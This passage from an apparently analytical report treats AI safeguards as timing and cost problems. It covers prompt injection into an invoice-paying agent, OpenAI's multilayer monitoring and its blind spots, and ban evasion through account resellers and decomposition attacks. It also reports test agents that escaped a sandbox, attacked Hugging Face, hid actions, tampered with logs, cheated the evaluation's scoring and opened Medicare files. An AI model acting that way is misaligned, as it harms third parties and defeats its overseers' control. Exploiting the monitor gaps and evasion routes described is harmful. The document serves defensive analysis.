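Suppose the thief can first make the file four times smaller. Developers often store weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, usually with some loss of quality, and a thief may accept that loss. The transfer then takes about 7 hours, and the thief finishes three hours before the security team does. A company that calculated *N* from the size of the file on its own disks would have claimed a margin it didn't have. It should use the size of the smallest version that somebody would still want to steal.

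The company could tighten the limit to 2 megabytes a second, at which even the smaller file would take about 35 hours to leave. But the limit has to apply to all exits combined, since four exits at 10 megabytes a second each would let the full terabyte out in 7 hours. It also has to leave room for legitimate traffic. Anthropic found that imposing limits forced it to understand how data was leaving its systems, which helped its detection and response.

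If the thief copies at only 1 megabyte a second, the smaller file takes 69 hours, which gives the defender more time to respond. But an alarm that reacts to unusual volume may never sound at that speed, in which case *D* has no upper limit. To claim credit for the alarm, a company needs to know how long detection takes at the speed the thief would choose, which is probably not the easiest speed to detect.

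In the example, earlier detection would be an easier way to leave enough time for a response than a tighter limit. Under Anthropic's two-party control, an employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. If an attempt to bypass this procedure raises an alarm before any data moves, the company has the full 7 hours for a response that takes 4. An alarm after the transfer is too late because the company can't take the weights back.

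### Agents that read untrusted text

Copying a terabyte takes hours, but an agent that follows a planted instruction can do damage in seconds. Suppose a company has an agent that reads incoming invoices and pays them, and a fraudster hides a line in one invoice telling it to send €8,000 to a new account. If the agent can use the company's bank account freely, *N* is the few seconds it takes to order a transfer. A person can't respond that quickly, so the company has to increase *N*.

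The company could limit the agent's permissions so that it can pay only accounts on a list it cannot edit. The planted instruction then fails, even if nobody notices it. The fraudster might still get the agent to pay a genuine supplier twice, but that loss is smaller and the company can probably recover it.

The company could require a person to approve each payment. This puts the delay where Sandia's engineers would want it, after someone has had a chance to notice the fraud. Because the money doesn't move until the person has looked, a slow reviewer only delays the payment, but an inattentive one could still let the €8,000 go through. A clerk who approves two hundred payments a day, relying on a summary that the agent wrote after reading the fraudster's text, is a weak detector.

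The bank could also make the action reversible. If it holds every payment to a new account for 24 hours, a nightly review will usually be fast enough, even if staff don't act on it until morning. This works for payments, edited files and changed settings, but not for disclosure, because the bank can't recall a customer list once it has been emailed to a stranger.

In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C focuses mainly on this kind of design. He wants ordinary program code, rather than another language model, to limit what the system can do. He suggests that when a model reads text from an outsider, its privileges should drop to those the outsider would have. Under that rule, the agent could read the invoice and fill in a form, but it could not pay while the invoice was in its context. This would make agents less convenient, since people buy them partly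 so that one program can read a message and act on it.

Later work applies the idea to power grids, water systems and hospitals. In *SoK*, a review from the Australian research agency CSIRO, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) recommend "bounded deployment" as the default for high-risk or irreversible actions. This means the operator limits in advance what the AI system may do, what it connects to and how far the consequences of a mistake can spread. Measures include narrow permissions, isolation, human approval and a way to roll changes back. They also recommend separating systems that advise from systems that act.

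Their example shows why human approval alone is not enough. A grid operator uses an AI assistant to diagnose faults. An attacker tampers with a document the assistant consults, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. The person at the desk is short of time, has had too many alerts that day, and accepts the recommendation because it looks like normal procedure. Other tools then reuse the wrong information, which slows recovery.

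### Measuring the whole delay

Thapa and colleagues propose five criteria for judging whether a security technique would be useful in critical infrastructure. The first is "detection-to-containment latency", which, despite its name, they measure from the start of the incident or unsafe behaviour. The measurement ends when the operator has contained the problem, switched to a safe fallback or handed control to someone else, so it equals *D* + *R*. Starting before detection is right, because measuring from detection would give an excellent score to an operator who took a month to notice an attack and then ended it within a minute.

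A measure of response time has to cover detecting the problem, checking that the alert is real, working out what it means, escalating it, getting approval, acting, and confirming that the action worked. Researchers usually report a detector's accuracy or speed, which describe only the first step. In a hypothetical control room, detection might take 2 minutes, checking the alert 10, interpreting it 5, escalation 10, approval 15, isolating the system 3 and confirmation 5, a total of 50 minutes. A detector twice as fast would save one minute. Authorising the shift engineer in advance to isolate the system could save most of the 25 minutes that escalation and approval take.

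Pre-authorisation means that false alarms also shut systems down. Thapa and colleagues note that infrastructure operators run their systems continuously and tolerate few false positives, and that a fast detector can fail their criterion if its alerts are too numerous or too vague to act on.

The criterion supplies only one side of the inequality, the response time. Fifty minutes is fast enough against a thief who needs a day but too slow against an automated attack that needs ten minutes, so a maximum latency would be arbitrary unless the requirement also named the attacker. Thapa and colleagues offer their criteria as analytical requirements, not as a complete compliance framework. They base them on a review of published literature, acknowledge that evidence about failures that spread between systems is still sparse, and have not measured the latency of any real operator.

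### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's incidents provide some measurements. In July 2026 the company was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol. It ran them as agents in a sandbox isolated from the internet, with certain safeguards switched off to show the models' full abilities. The agents escaped and, on July 11–13, attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models were trying to solve the evaluation's problems, and nobody had intended the attack.

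Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20. *D* was nine days, counted from the first day of the attack. The attack lasted three days, so by the time OpenAI knew what had happened, there was nothing left to interrupt at Hugging Face.

Staff had earlier chances to notice. The technical report describes agents using an internal software server to communicate with one another in May, and causing an outage on it in early July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents' message board was wiped and how they rebuilt it. Yet The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that for about two months nobody realised what the agents were doing. An outage is easy to notice but harder to recognise as the work of one's own test subjects. *D* should run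 until somebody has recognised this, because until then the natural response is to repair the server.

Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had monitors for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that departs from what the developer intends, but was not running them in the evaluations where the incident began. This seems to be the main reason for the delay. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. As with the classifiers that Anthropic switched off for its contractors, where the company applied the control mattered more than how good the control was.

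OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its newer monitors running. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to stop the agents. In the terms used here, *N* was more than 30 hours and *D* was half an hour, which left enough time for almost any competent response.

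That result should be discounted somewhat. Diario TI points out that OpenAI ran the replay itself and that nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI also expanded the system after the incident, so the developers knew what kind of behaviour it should catch. And no monitors were present when the agents were recorded, so the agents had no reason to hide from them. Agents that expected monitoring might have behaved differently, and the recorded agents did try to hide some of their actions. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that some 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board in the week to July 13, and that their efforts to fool the evaluation's scoring system included attempts to tamper with logs.

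The 30-hour margin also depends on which event counts as the loss. The replayed alarm left ample time to respond if the loss is the breach of Hugging Face, but it came half an hour too late if the requirement is that no agent ever leaves its sandbox. Only a stronger sandbox would have met that requirement.

A less conspicuous incident went worse by this measure: on June 18 an OpenAI agent opened files on a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, and OpenAI didn't learn of it until August, at least six weeks later. Opening a file takes almost no time, so *N* was close to zero once the agent had access. Faster detection might have limited how many files it opened, but if those files held confidential information, only limiting the agent's access would have protected it.

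### How reliable the later findings are

A company can't close every route or warn every victim until it knows what the attacker did, so finding that out is part of the response too. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had six days on OpenAI's premises to study the Hugging Face attack for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. The three relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the records. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes their finding that a manual analysis would have been "completely infeasible" in the time. The investigators noticed no case of the model lying to them, but were not confident they would have caught one.

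Wijk told reporters that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed it. A live monitor that reads an agent's reasoning before deciding whether to raise an alarm may likewise accept the agent's excuse, and then *D* continues until something else exposes the agent. OpenAI had also limited the investigators' scope to a single week, so their 91-page report is the fullest account of that week but gives a less complete picture of the earlier signs.

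### What OpenAI's response times add up to

After the incident, OpenAI published targets that allow an estimate of its *D* + *R*. As of August, it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors surfaced a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, it expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports these figures and an estimate that monitoring adds 20% to the computing used by the monitored models.

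The second half hour is the better part of the design because staff who can't decide must stop the activity, so confusion can't lengthen *R* indefinitely. If a similar rule had covered the sandbox in early July, an unexplained outage might have been enough to pause the tests.

The monitors also need time before they report anything. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes four layers of monitoring. Probes that use little compute look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, a second model reviews what the probes flag, an investigating agent reconstructs the case, and a last layer compares it with other records on sensitive workloads. Because the probes may miss unfamiliar misbehaviour, OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag. If the probes missed a new behaviour completely, the reviewer would first see it after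 20 instances on average, and would still have to recognise it.

The most sensitive training runs go straight to the reviewer without passing through the probes. As of October, the reviewer checked them at the end of each turn, the stretch of work an agent does before it hands back a result, and whenever an agent condensed its notes to free up memory. OpenAI was moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. With checks that often, a problem would lead to a decision within 90 minutes, allowing 30 minutes until the next check, 30 to alert and 30 to decide, if every stage meets its target and the reviewer spots the problem the first time.

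Stopping the model adds little to the response time. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), by November OpenAI could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of the order, and had an automatic stop for when monitoring finds that a model in training has reached the internet. The automatic stop removes the half hour for a decision in that case, where the delay matters most.

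Ninety minutes is short compared with the 30 hours that the agents took in July, but it is less reassuring given Greenblatt's report that, in the same incident, the agents developed a cheat that worked across the whole evaluation within four hours. More capable agents will presumably need less time for both, and *N* can shrink from one model to the next even if the monitors stay the same.

In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. The Tribune reports that monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The training run was still under way at that point, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days.

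This is better evidence than the replay because it was not staged. But the 18 minutes cover only the time until the review began, and *R* lasts until the agent has stopped. The agent had also queried a public chatbot, so the response came too late to prevent all outside contact, though probably early enough to prevent another attack on the scale of July's.

Both measurements of OpenAI's controls come from OpenAI itself. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research examined the monitoring as it stood on July 21 and found flaws, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. It also reports that the evaluators had not verified OpenAI's repairs when they published.

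### Containment and monitoring as conditions for training

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases to safety-critical industries and treat them as arguments about deployment. The Hugging Face attack happened before deployment, during a test of a model that was not planned for public release in that form. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI regards full safety cases as a long-term aim and doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

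The principle had a precedent in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which already required safeguards during development, regardless of plans for release, once a model reached the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability. The September proposal ties the duty to the training run rather than to a capability level, so a developer couldn't put off the paperwork until a test had shown the model to be dangerous.

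The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines, which rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment, developers should avoid rewarding models that cheat on their tasks. For containment, they should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes using versions of the model in training, and attack every service the model could reach. For monitoring, they should run a live, high-recall system that alerts a person on call and automatically pauses the affected run before harm results. They should also store transcripts in a form nobody can alter.

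Several of these measures respond to failures in July. Unalterable transcripts would thwart agents that try to tamper with logs. Attacking the surrounding services matters because the agents communicated through one of them. OpenAI also concluded in its technical report that prevention, detection and mitigation must be independent of one another. A single compromised server that both lets agents out and hides their messages shortens *N* and lengthens *D*.

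Tuning a monitor for high recall usually produces more false alarms, which makes it harder to pause training automatically at every flag. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one transcript in 10,000 and a training run produces a million a day. Pausing at every flag would stop the run a hundred times a day, and engineers would soon look for ways to switch the monitor off. More layers of review can filter out false alarms, but the time each layer takes counts against the same *N*. A safety case would have to show that the alerts left after review are few enough to act on and arrive early enough to be useful.

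Detection and response have one advantage in training, which is that a developer can switch off its own agents because it owns the computers they run on. Unlike a fraudster, an agent that has been switched off can't open a new account or come back from another country. This advantage lasts until an agent does something that a pause can't undo, such as copying its weights to someone else's server or passing on a confidential file. For a training run, *N* is the time until that happens, and the purpose of containment is to make it longer.

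OpenAI has since acted on part of this. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company trains its frontier models without live internet access, relies most on sandboxing and monitoring when it knows least about a model's alignment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI says the lesson from July is that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone, and its own tests support that. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that when the company had its strongest models attack the rebuilt boundaries, they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. Finding these before training resumed let the company close them, but the models may well have missed others.

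The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not apply to an agent working for OpenAI's staff or its customers. They are also one company's proposal, with no outside body to enforce them. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, did not know whether they would be enough but thought a company that fully carried them out would be far ahead of current practice.

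In a later proposal, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, suggested that companies should have to show adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit. They want the criteria for the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor how the models work, because the company has found that monitoring gets harder as capability grows. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits. If OpenAI is right about the trend, more capable models will take longer to catch and need less time to do harm, so a response time that is adequate today will need to be measured again for each new model.

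## Detecting and excluding attackers who try repeatedly

How much a ban should count toward a robustness requirement depends largely on how hard it is for the banned user to return. A developer can permanently shut down its own agent if it finds the agent misbehaving, but it can only close the account of an outsider who misuses a public assistant, and that person may open another. The ban achieves almost nothing if opening a new account takes a minute, but it may end the attempt if doing so takes a week of work.

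### How a ban becomes a cost

Suppose an attacker wants 60 dangerous answers from the hosted assistant and needs five tries to get each one, or 300 tries in all. The company flags one try in ten and closes an account after five flags, so the attacker collects about 30 flags and loses six accounts. If replacing an account takes 20 hours because the attacker has to get past an identity check, the bans add 120 hours to the attack.

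The time an attacker loses to bans is the number of bans multiplied by the time it takes to replace an account. If the monitors improve and flag one try in five, that time doubles from 120 hours to 240. If the attacker then finds a way to replace an account in 10 hours, it falls back to 120. If replacing an account takes no time, the attacker loses none, however good the monitors are. A company that reports only how many attacks its monitors catch leaves out how long it takes a banned attacker to get a new account.

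How well usage limits work also depends on the price of an account. If the company allows each account two sensitive biology answers a day, collecting 60 answers takes 30 days with one account but only one day with 30 accounts.

Stronger exclusion also makes mistakes more serious. Suppose the assistant has a million legitimate users and the company wrongly bans one in 10,000 of them. A hundred innocent people lose their accounts, which may be more than the number of real attackers. This is only a nuisance if they can register again, but a strict identity check keeps them out as effectively as it keeps out attackers. The company therefore needs fewer false alarms or a quick appeals process before it can safely stop banned users from returning.

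### Testing bans without banning the testers

Clymer and colleagues leave their testers' accounts open and count each would-be ban as added hours, partly because real bans would make the results more volatile.

In the main evaluation, testers work through a set of harmful requests in any order. They can reword a request, break it into parts or combine material from several conversations. A grader scores the result from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unguarded assistant's. Testers earn more for fulfilling more requests in less time, so they have a reason to avoid the penalties.

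The separate ban evaluation determines the size of the penalty. Some ways around identity checks are illegal, and the developer can't ask its testers to try them, so experts estimate how long those would take. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer needs to run this evaluation only once for a given set of identity checks. That seems optimistic, because a market in ready-made accounts could develop while the checks stay the same, and the measured 20 hours would then be out of date.

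The two evaluations together produce a "safeguard evasion cost" curve for each tester, which plots requests fulfilled against hours spent evading safeguards. The developer combines the curves and extrapolates them to longer projects.

The shape of the curve matters as much as its average slope. One tester might need four hours for every request, or 240 hours for 60 requests. Another might get nothing for 50 hours, then find a universal jailbreak and fulfil all 60 requests with little further effort. If most testers are like the first and a few are like the second, an average curve will understate the danger from those few.

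### From hours to expected damage

A figure in hours doesn't show whether a product is safe enough to release. Clymer and colleagues use an "uplift model" to convert it into an estimate of how much extra damage the release would cause. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary by the AI Security Institute, which helped produce the safety case, presents this conversion as the main contribution because a developer can compare the result with a threshold.

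The uplift is

U(A_post) = R(A_post) − R(A_none),

where A_post means releasing the assistant with its safeguards, A_none means not releasing it, and R is the expected damage per year in each case. (R and D stand for risk and damage here, not for the response and detection times of the previous section.) The two risks are

R(A_none) = *aD* ∫ p_none(*t*) f_T(*t*) d*t*

R(A_post) = *aD* ∫ p_post(*t*) f_T(*t*) d*t*,

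with both integrals running from zero to infinity. Here *a* is the expected number of attempts in a year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The variable *t* is the time an attacker invests, and p_none(*t*) and p_post(*t*) are the probabilities that an attempt of that length succeeds without the assistant and with the safeguarded assistant. T is the time that attackers are willing to invest, which varies from one to another, and f_T is its probability density. The integral therefore averages the chance of success over patient and impatient attackers. (The published formula for R(A_none) contains p_pre instead of p_none, which doesn't fit the definitions given alongside it.)

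The safeguards enter through one more equation:

p_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = p_pre(*r*/*Q*).

The function p_pre gives the probability of success with an unguarded assistant, *r* is a number of requests, and *Q* is the number of requests an attacker would make per day without safeguards, so *r* requests would take *r*/*Q* days. *E*(*r*) is the total time spent evading safeguards to get those *r* requests answered, including the penalties for bans. It is a random variable because some attackers are quicker than others. The equation assumes that safeguards only slow the project down, so an attacker who has spent *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days has made as much progress as someone with an unguarded assistant would have made in *r*/*Q* days.

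Only *E*(*r*) comes from testing the safeguards. Experts on the threat estimate *a*, *D*, the distribution of T and p_none, and they use tests of the model's dangerous capabilities to estimate p_pre and *Q*.

### A worked case

The attacker from the earlier example needs 60 answers and would ask for three a day, so with an unguarded assistant the project takes 60/3 = 20 days. With safeguards, getting past the refusals and classifiers takes four hours per answer, for a total of 240 hours, or 30 eight-hour days. Six bans at 20 hours each add 120 hours, or 15 days. *E*(60) is therefore 30 + 15 = 45 days, and the whole project takes 20 + 45 = 65 days. The equation becomes p_post(65) = p_pre(20).

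The delay reduces risk only if some attackers give up before the 65 days are over. Suppose an attacker who finishes all the work has a 10% chance of causing the harm, and one who stops early has none. Without any assistant, the same work takes 200 days. There are five attempts a year, and each success causes €200 million of damage, so *aD* is €1 billion. The table also uses an invented distribution of how long attackers keep working before they give up.

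| Situation | Days needed | Attempts that last that long | Average chance of success | Expected damage per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 5% | 0.5% | €5 million | none |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 80% | 8% | €80 million | €75 million |
| Refusals and classifiers, no bans | 50 | 35% | 3.5% | €35 million | €30 million |
| Refusals, classifiers and bans | 65 | 20% | 2% | €20 million | €15 million |

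In this case the bans halve the uplift, from €30 million to €15 million. If the threshold were €20 million, the developer could release the assistant only with the bans in place.

The result depends heavily on how patient attackers are. If 75% of them would persist for 65 days, the expected damage with every safeguard in place would be €75 million, hardly less than with none. Few people have ever made such an attempt, so nobody can directly observe how long attackers would persist, and the developer has to rely on expert judgement.

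Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They acknowledge that some are false, but think a developer can choose each one to err toward overstating the risk. One is that the assistant affects risk only through time. Attackers can also spend money, and a purchased jailbreak could replace most of the 30 days in the example. Another assumption is that attackers would make the same requests in the same order as they would to an unguarded assistant. The equation also adds evasion time to project time, as though an attacker couldn't work on both at once. Someone who looks for jailbreaks while waiting for an experiment would need fewer than 65 days.

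Erring on the side of caution at every step can overstate the risk, and Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations that keep doing this would "cry wolf" and burden companies for no benefit.

### If the safeguards fail overnight

Even if a developer measures everything correctly, someone might publish a universal jailbreak the week after release. Clymer and colleagues simulate this with novices who start their attempts at random times. On a chosen day, the jailbreak appears, and the assistant then behaves as though it had no safeguards. Attackers who are partway through keep their progress and continue at the faster pace that the lack of safeguards allows.

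The danger rises gradually, because attackers still have work to do after the jailbreak appears. In the published simulation, annualised risk crosses the threshold after three months, then levels off. The developer acts before then, because its policy is to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the assistant.

Both figures are illustrative. The three-month figure comes from example parameters in what Clymer and colleagues call a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and they describe the one-month period as arbitrary. They also recommend that developers rehearse their response before release, which would at least show whether a month is realistic.

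The three-month period starts when the jailbreak appears, but the one-month period starts when the developer identifies the rising risk, so the developer has about two months to notice it. If people trade the jailbreak privately for ten weeks before the developer's red team finds it, a month-long response will finish too late. The developer in the safety case tries to prevent this by testing continuously after release and buying jailbreaks on black markets.

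The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts or when they start. A well-publicised jailbreak might attract people who would otherwise never have tried, and risk would then cross the threshold sooner.

The argument fails for faster threats. If a jailbreak let somebody cause large-scale harm within days, a one-month response would not meet the timing condition for any detection-based control. Clymer and colleagues say their safety case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, and they leave those threats as an open question. A company could not use their example to justify relying on bans to stop a quick cyberattack.

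### Released weights

Even for slow threats, bans add hours to an attack only if the provider can see how people use the model, link related requests, keep enough records to notice a pattern, and keep a banned person out. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all four abilities, because anyone can then run the model privately.

If the developer releases the AI model's weights, the ban penalties in *E*(*r*) drop to zero in the uplift model. Removing the AI model's trained refusals may still take some effort, but once one person has done it and shared the altered copy, *E*(*r*) is close to zero for everybody else. The uplift in the worked case would return to €75 million. The developer also can't restrict access to copies that other people hold, so it loses the last resort in its one-month plan. The same applies if someone steals the weights.

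Clymer and colleagues exclude released models from their safety case but mention a different argument for them, that society can become harder to harm. For example, operators of critical infrastructure could use AI to find and fix their own vulnerabilities. In the model, such measures reduce the damage from each success or the probability of success without changing the evasion time. A developer could try to claim credit for them, but other people would have to do most of the work.

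### What a new account costs in 2026

For hosted models, the weak point is the price of a replacement account. The best public evidence on this comes from people trying to get around regional blocks and usage rules. Their aims differ from those of would-be weapon makers, but both groups need replacement accounts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models. According to Anthropic, they made more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of some 670 per account. They bought access through resellers, who run large networks of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed this traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

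An account that lasts 670 exchanges would be more than enough for a project that needs 60 answers. However, the requests in these campaigns were mostly ordinary coding and reasoning tasks, which look harmless one at a time. A monitor designed to detect weapons questions might have closed the accounts much earlier. The companies also had far more money than the novice in the safety case, although a novice can buy from the same resellers.

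Anthropic eventually connected the accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, and a ban can't undo exchanges that have already happened.

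Anthropic has since made accounts harder to get. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reported in April that the company had begun asking some users for government identification. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that users must present a physical document, not a scan or photocopy, and may have to take a live selfie. The company requires this only for a few uses and when certain checks trigger it.

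Resellers responded by recruiting people with genuine documents. *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers* (Cheng, November 2026) describes Indonesians who register accounts for customers in China. One student said each completed job paid 50,000 rupiah (about $3), of which she kept 20,000 for recruiting the worker. Some devices required a face check, and the job ended if the worker failed it. But a worker using their own identity card should usually pass.

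The check correctly identifies who opened the account, but somebody else uses it. If the company bans the account, it excludes an Indonesian student who may never have typed a prompt, and the customer buys another account. Asking for a new selfie whenever an account collects several flags for suspicious activity would be harder to evade, because the customer would have to find the same student again.

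The $3 is only the workers' share of the price, which also covers the subscription and the reseller's profit. Even at a hypothetical $100 per account, six replacements would cost $600, a small part of the $30,000 that the safety case allows a novice. If buying each replacement takes an hour, the six bans in the worked case add six hours instead of 120. The project then takes just under 51 days instead of 65, which removes nearly all the credit for the bans.

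Business accounts are another way to get access. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* relays a report that resellers obtain enterprise agreements through shell companies, some American and others based in Southeast Asia or the Middle East. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* quotes an occupant of a Beijing office building who counted six such businesses among its roughly 30 tenants. This evidence is second-hand or single-source, but it agrees with Anthropic's description of the trade.

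All of this evidence over-represents people who succeeded, because someone who fails an identity check and gives up never appears in a report about resellers. IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* describes developers who argue that the hurdles keep many people in China from holding their own accounts, which is partly why the resellers have customers. It also repeats unconfirmed claims that some resellers store their customers' conversations and may sell them, which would give a person planning a serious crime reason to worry.

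Another weakness is delay, as bans on influence operations show. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* covers accounts that OpenAI announced it had banned in October 2026. One group, traced to Iran, had used ChatGPT to edit articles and pitch them to news outlets under invented bylines. OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles, the earliest from July 2025. If the group used ChatGPT from the start, it had about 15 months before the ban. A ban that late may still prevent more propaganda articles, but the delay would be far too long for a weapons project.

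### Recognising a harmful sequence of requests

A ban also needs a trigger, and a careful attacker may never send a request that looks dangerous. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, study "decomposition attacks", in which someone splits a harmful task into parts that each seem innocent and then combines the answers. They mention the man who detonated a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, a question no sensible filter would block on its own.

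The obvious remedy is to judge a user's requests together. Brown and colleagues built a monitor that keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and asks a language model whether they together indicate misuse. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen harmful case than to a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. With one language model as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 when requests were judged singly to 0.86 when each user's requests were judged together. With a smaller model trained for the task, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

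An attacker who knew about the monitor could still weaken it by hiding harmful requests among many harmless ones. This sharply increased false positives for every classifier Brown and colleagues tried. They also assumed that the provider can trace all of a person's requests to that person, but the resale market makes this doubtful.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), by some of the same researchers, drops that assumption. Its monitor groups each new request with similar ones from all users and checks whether the group looks like a single attack spread over many accounts. In tests, it caught more of these attacks than standard monitors, which did badly when the evidence was spread out. The extra checking added little delay for most requests, though the slowest 1% took noticeably longer.

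Similarity between requests doesn't prove that one person sent them, however. A hundred students with the same homework can look like one attacker with a hundred accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem limits any monitor that sees only the requests and the connections between accounts. The paper describes two situations in which the provider sees exactly the same traffic, but a single attacker collects all the answers in one and unrelated people receive them in the other. Such a monitor must treat both situations alike, so it either lets the attack through or blocks innocent users.

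The share of legitimate requests a monitor must refuse to stop attackers depends on how recognisable legitimate users are. Sun and colleagues calculated this share for 91 programming tasks, assuming a monitor that knows exactly what each request would contribute to a harmful task and an attacker who makes one attempt at each part. If legitimate users who need the same help keep stable, familiar accounts, the monitor can stop every attack by refusing newcomers, which means refusing about 0.8% of those users' requests. If those users, like the attacker, appear as strangers each time, the monitor has to refuse 17.5% of their requests.

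Retries remove most of that advantage. With familiar users and refusals capped at 1%, the attacker succeeds 37% of the time with two attempts at each part and 92% of the time with sixteen. Sun and colleagues also tested existing monitors, including an adaptation of the design that groups similar requests. On kinds of task new to the monitors, every monitor that kept false refusals within the limits let through at least 99% of attacks on the first attempt.

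These are synthetic tasks with constructed traffic, and a real provider may have better clues, such as the shared payment methods that helped expose DeepSeek's accounts. Sun and colleagues paired every attack request with a harmless request for the same thing, which makes detection about as hard as it can be. A monitor should do better in areas where few legitimate users ask such questions.

The proof also shows which improvements would help. In the same tests, an ideal monitor with information about who was combining the answers stopped every attack without refusing any legitimate requests. A better language model can't supply that information. Sun and colleagues conclude that providers need to link identities reliably, make each new identity hard to obtain, or control how people use the answers. The 92% figure assumes that attackers can retry without penalty. If the provider bans the account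 after each blocked attempt and replacing it takes 20 hours, an attacker must spend 300 hours opening accounts before making a sixteenth attempt at one part of the task.

As of 2026, detection across a sequence of requests is a promising area of research and already part of Anthropic's work against distillation. However, no published test shows that it remains effective against an attacker who can easily get more unconnected accounts. A developer could reasonably count it toward a robustness requirement only with evidence of how well it links an attacker's accounts.

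### Logs and privacy

A monitor of this kind needs a record that persists between requests. If a provider deletes each request as soon as it has answered it, a filter can still block individual requests, but the monitor can't count five flags against the same user. A provider that promises business customers immediate deletion therefore loses most of the benefit of bans for those customers, unless it keeps some other record.

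A provider could keep only the date and score of each flag and discard the text. That would be enough to trigger a ban, but nobody could later check whether the flags were justified, which matters to a user who appeals. Keeping 30 requests per user, as Brown and colleagues do, is a compromise that stores far less than a full history but retains the most sensitive part. For example, the provider would still have a nurse's questions about fatal doses long after deleting her requests for recipes.

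Identity records involve a similar choice, because deleting them early protects honest users if the data leaks but also helps banned users return. A ban can apply to a person rather than an email address only if someone keeps enough of the record to recognise the same face or document later. For Claude, an outside company, Persona, holds the documents and selfies that users submit. Anthropic can consult them, for instance to review an appeal, but doesn't copy the images to its own systems. It promises to use the data only to confirm who people are and to meet its legal and safety obligations.

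### Work split across providers

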